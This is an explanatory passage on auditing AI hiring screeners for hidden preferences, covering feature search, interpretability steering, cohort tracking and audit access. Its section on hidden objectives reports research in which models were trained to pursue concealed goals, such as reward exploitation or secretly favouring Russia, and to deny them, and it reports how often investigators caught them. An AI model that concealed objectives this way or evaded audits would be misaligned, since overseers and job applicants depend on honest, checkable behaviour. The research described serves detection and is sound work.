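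Some of the 40 people hired at random may be bad at the job, and they take places that other applicants would have had. The insurer could limit the lottery to people who meet its basic requirements. Even a limited lottery would be too risky for hiring surgeons or pilots. A cheaper option is to pay a random sample of rejected and selected applicants to handle ten invented claims, and have markers grade the results without knowing who wrote them. This measures how people handle claims rather than how they behave over a year in the office, but it doesn't require hiring anyone. It also lets the auditor compare people who did equally well and ask what else distinguishes those the screener rejected.

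### Searching past decisions for patterns

Software can help with that last question by searching applications for features that separate selected people from rejected ones. The auditor needs the full text of the applications, including the rejected ones, and the screener's decision on each.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, does this in three steps. First, a sparse autoencoder, a kind of neural network, represents each text as a small number of active features, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. A statistical model then selects the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts where a feature is strong with texts where it is absent and describes the difference. For the insurer, one description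 might be "mentions going along with a decision the applicant disagreed with".

Many of the features that predict selection will be qualifications. At the second step, the auditor can include experience, education and skills in the statistical model to find features that still predict selection among similarly qualified people. But she can only adjust for qualifications she has measured.

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use comparisons between pairs of texts instead. A language model reads two cover letters at a time, names the features on which they differ and decides which letter has more of each. A second step groups similar descriptions, and a statistical model combines thousands of these judgements into a score for every letter on every feature. If two letters' scores on a feature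 differ by Δ and the language model mentions that feature, the chance that it names the first letter as stronger is:

σ(Δ + β)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures the model's tendency to favour whichever letter comes first. Estimating β separately keeps this tendency out of the scores.

They tested the method on 200 invented cover letters in which they had planted 16 features, such as years of experience or involvement in open-source software. It found all 16 for $3.45. A powerful language model that was given all the letters and asked for the differences found 13 for $0.26. The result is encouraging, but the planted features were almost unrelated to one another, which made them easier to separate than the traits of real people. When Arnaudo and colleagues applied the method to online debates, the features it discovered predicted which of two replies had changed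 someone's mind only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Older methods did about as well. A search can therefore find sensible features that still leave most of the outcome unexplained.

### Controlling false findings

A search through thousands of features will turn up some that match the hiring decisions by chance. To guard against this, auditors can search one part of the data and test the results on another, called a held-out sample. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) similarly recommends pairing a large-scale search with statistical tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

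*Beyond Job Titles* (2026) shows how many plausible findings can fail a check on held-out text. It used GPT-6 Luna to propose differences between groups of job advertisements and a second model to test them on text that had been set aside. For comparisons between months, GPT-6 Luna proposed 82 differences with the help of a sparse autoencoder, 45 from the text alone and 42 from a method that groups similar advertisements. None of the 169 survived correction for the number of tests. The autoencoder version cost $17.50 for 86 comparisons, while the other two cost about $0.30 each.

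The insurer could split 10,000 past applications in half, search the first 5,000 and test the most promising features on the second 5,000. Suppose 3% of applicants, or 150 people in the second half, mention going along with a decision they disagreed with. If the screener selected 30% of them and 15% of everyone else, the gap would be about four times its standard error, which is strong evidence. If it selected only 20% of them, the gap would be about one and a half times its standard error, and the auditor would probably dismiss it. This kind of search would therefore miss rare traits and weak preferences unless the dataset were very large.

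A pattern that survives is still only a correlation, since the people who mention accepting decisions may also be older or write better. But the auditor now has a named trait that she can check with a paired test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates a similar sequence for language models that make hiring decisions. It tests proposed concepts on growing numbers of applications and drops those with no sign of an effect. It reports those that remain significant after correction and seldom appear in the model's stated reasoning. Its findings in hiring include a preference for applicants with Black-sounding names, so the procedure can find a real bias, though this one was already familiar.

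Searches can also turn up trivial differences. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used similar tools to compare language models' responses. Some of the differences it found were meaningful, such as how often a response ended with a polite offer of more help, but others concerned punctuation or corrupted characters. An auditor would have to sort through a similar mixture to decide which differences to check with a paired test.

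A less ambitious version starts with a fixed set of measurable features. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) used such a set to explain why nine AI evaluators preferred some models' cover letters to others. All nine rewarded letters that closely resembled the job advertisement and penalised letters with more paragraphs or an angrier tone. The penalty for anger is one of the few published hints that screeners might dislike outspoken applicants. This evidence is weak because an angry letter is different from a candid one, and the evaluators also penalised an emotionally neutral tone.

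### Looking inside the model

An auditor who can inspect a model's internals as well as its answers can examine how it represents an applicant. As a language model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, and moving along it makes the concept stronger or weaker.

Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how hiring decisions changed when they changed the signs of race or sex on a résumé. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the models they tested treated the groups almost equally. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. In the 63 résumés they examined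 where this change altered Claude Sonnet 4's decision, the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Reading a model's explanations is therefore a poor way to look for preferences.

To remove the bias, they averaged a model's activations for examples from each group and took the difference as the direction for race or sex. They then adjusted the activations whenever the model read an application:

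*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the original list of activations, *u* is the direction, and *v* · *u* measures how far the activations lie along it. The adjustment sets this measure to *b*, the midpoint between the two groups, for every applicant and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, with little loss of general ability in most of the models.

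An auditor could use the same technique to test for deference. She would find a direction for deference from pairs of deferential and outspoken passages, neutralise it, and count how many of the screener's decisions changed. She would repeat this with random directions to check that the changes were not just a side effect of altering the model. She would still have to name the trait, but she would not have to list every sign of it. Karvonen and Marks derived their race direction from explicit statements and names, and neutralising it also reduced a bias that came from applicants' colleges. A direction for deference might likewise capture signs such as choir membership, a modest cover letter or a story about keeping quiet.

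*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) comes closer to a method that works without naming the trait. Fuentes and Mueller compared sentences that experts and novices might write about themselves to find a direction for expertise inside a small model, Gemma-2-2B. Strengthening that direction raised the share of 111 résumés that the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and weakening it lowered the share to 24.8%. They report that this internal measure of competence differed between demographic groups even though hiring rates did not differ significantly.

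The insurer's auditor could add each of her 200 irrelevant details to an application and see which ones lower the model's internal estimate of competence. This might reveal a preference too weak to change many decisions under the current prompt but that could matter under another. Such a preference would be a warning, not a finding of steering, because a difference that never affects a decision harms nobody. The measure is also imperfect. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the model was evidently relying on something else. Both studies could examine only models whose inner workings are public, but many employers use commercial models they can only query.

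### Audits for hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues but that users are not told about and cannot see in ordinary use. A hiring screener secretly trained to favour one political party would have one. Researchers have practised finding such goals by deliberately training models to have them.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them about this objective. Three teams found it. They had the model's training data and its weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, while the fourth team could only send the model prompts.

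Four teams are too few to establish what an auditor needs, and people who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator, which examined 56 models. They trained 14 behaviours into the models, each in four ways, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. One model secretly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator had ten guesses after each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

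The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without access to the model's internals. It used a second model to write many different openings, which the model under investigation then continued as raw text. Tools that examined the internals helped with some models but performed worse overall than the best methods that did not. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

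This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to certify that a screener has no hidden loyalty. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better. But ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop gradually. None of the models was a hiring screener, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

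Unlike these investigators, an auditor of a screener knows that any harmful preference must eventually affect who gets selected, so she can combine a search for hidden objectives with the tests of decisions described above. Both could still miss an objective that the model acts on only in rare circumstances, such as when it screens applications to a particular ministry.

### How much access an auditor needs

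New York's auditor can work entirely from past records. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors of AI systems should at least have black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs they choose and see the outputs. Black-box access protects the vendor's code, works for any type of model and lets the auditor test cases that have not yet arisen. It is enough for validity tests and paired tests, including tests with hundreds of irrelevant details.

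Slightly more access can make these tests more sensitive. Suppose the insurer's model gives a deferential applicant a 70% probability of "yes" and an outspoken one 62%. If the system reports only the more likely answer, both receive a "yes" and the auditor sees no difference. If she can see the probabilities, she may detect the preference with far fewer applications. Black-box access cannot reveal what the vendor intended, as Cen and Alur point out. To learn that, she would need documents and training records.

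Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a screener ignores irrelevant traits, the auditor must prove otherwise, and a small or badly funded audit will usually clear the vendor. A regulator could reverse the presumption for widely used products and require the vendor to show that irrelevant details change selection rates by no more than, say, two percentage points. The vendor would have a reason to pay for a large test. This burden would be heavy for a small firm but easier to justify for a screener that many employers share.

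### Following who gets hired

All the methods so far examine a screener or its decisions. An auditor can also track the make-up of the people employers hire. That make-up reflects everything that influenced who was hired, including the advertisement, the keywords a recruiter chose and the final interview.

A single employer usually hires too few people for an audit to detect such a preference. If the insurer hires 40 claims handlers a year and the deferential share rises from 50% to 56%, it gains two or three more deferential handlers, which nobody would notice. If 50 insurers use the same screener and each hires 40 people, the same change across 2,000 hires is nearly four times its standard error, which is large enough to detect.

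The auditor would need a questionnaire that new employees answer on their first day, before the workplace changes them or outspoken people start to leave. An outside body should collect the answers so that employers never see them. Asking applicants the same questions would help, since a change in who applies could explain a change in who gets hired. Applicants may still tailor their answers, even after a promise of confidentiality.

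The questionnaire could reveal a preference nobody had named if it covered many subjects and the auditor measured how similar the recruits' answers were. When half of all applicants are deferential, two chosen at random differ in deference 50% of the time. If 80% of recruits are deferential, as in the earlier example, two of them differ only 32% of the time. The auditor could calculate this for 100 questions and look for those on which recruits are unusually similar compared with applicants. Some similarity will be legitimate, since claims handlers, for example, probably should be people who don't mind paperwork.

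A trend alone is not enough to identify the cause. If insurers adopted the screener in different years and the make-up of their recruits changed soon after each adoption, the screener would be a likely explanation. Comparing them with insurers that used another product would strengthen the case. Pooling data from different employers can also hide opposite preferences, as it did for the two American counties.

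The main drawback is delay, because the screener will have turned away thousands of people by the time several years of data reveal a preference. For a ministry or a police force, however, this may be the only method that would reveal a gradual change caused by small preferences at several stages. It is possible to assemble the data, since Bommasani and colleagues obtained several years of pymetrics records from many employers, although those records ended with the software's recommendations.

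The table compares the four designs:

| Design | Access | Data | Cost | Steering it detects | Steering it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity tests | Ability to query the screener; the employer's cooperation for random admission | Invented pairs, or work results from people the screener rejected | Low for invented pairs, high for random hiring | Reactions to irrelevant details; scores unrelated to good work | Details left out of the test; small preferences in an otherwise accurate screener; traits wrongly listed as qualifications |
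| Searching decisions | Past decisions and full applications | Thousands of applications, including rejected ones, with a held-out sample | Low for computing, higher for obtaining data and confirming results | Unexpected preferences that leave traces in the text | Rare traits, weak preferences and traits that applications do not reveal |
| Examining the model | Usually the model's weights, and ideally its training data | Contrasting examples, test applications and training records | High, because it requires specialists | Preferences with an identifiable internal direction; some planted objectives | Well-concealed objectives; preferences introduced outside the model |
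| Following cohorts | Cooperation from many employers | Several years of confidential questionnaires from applicants and recruits | High, and slow | Small preferences that add up across stages and employers | Opposite preferences that cancel out; traits the questionnaire omits; the exact source of a change |
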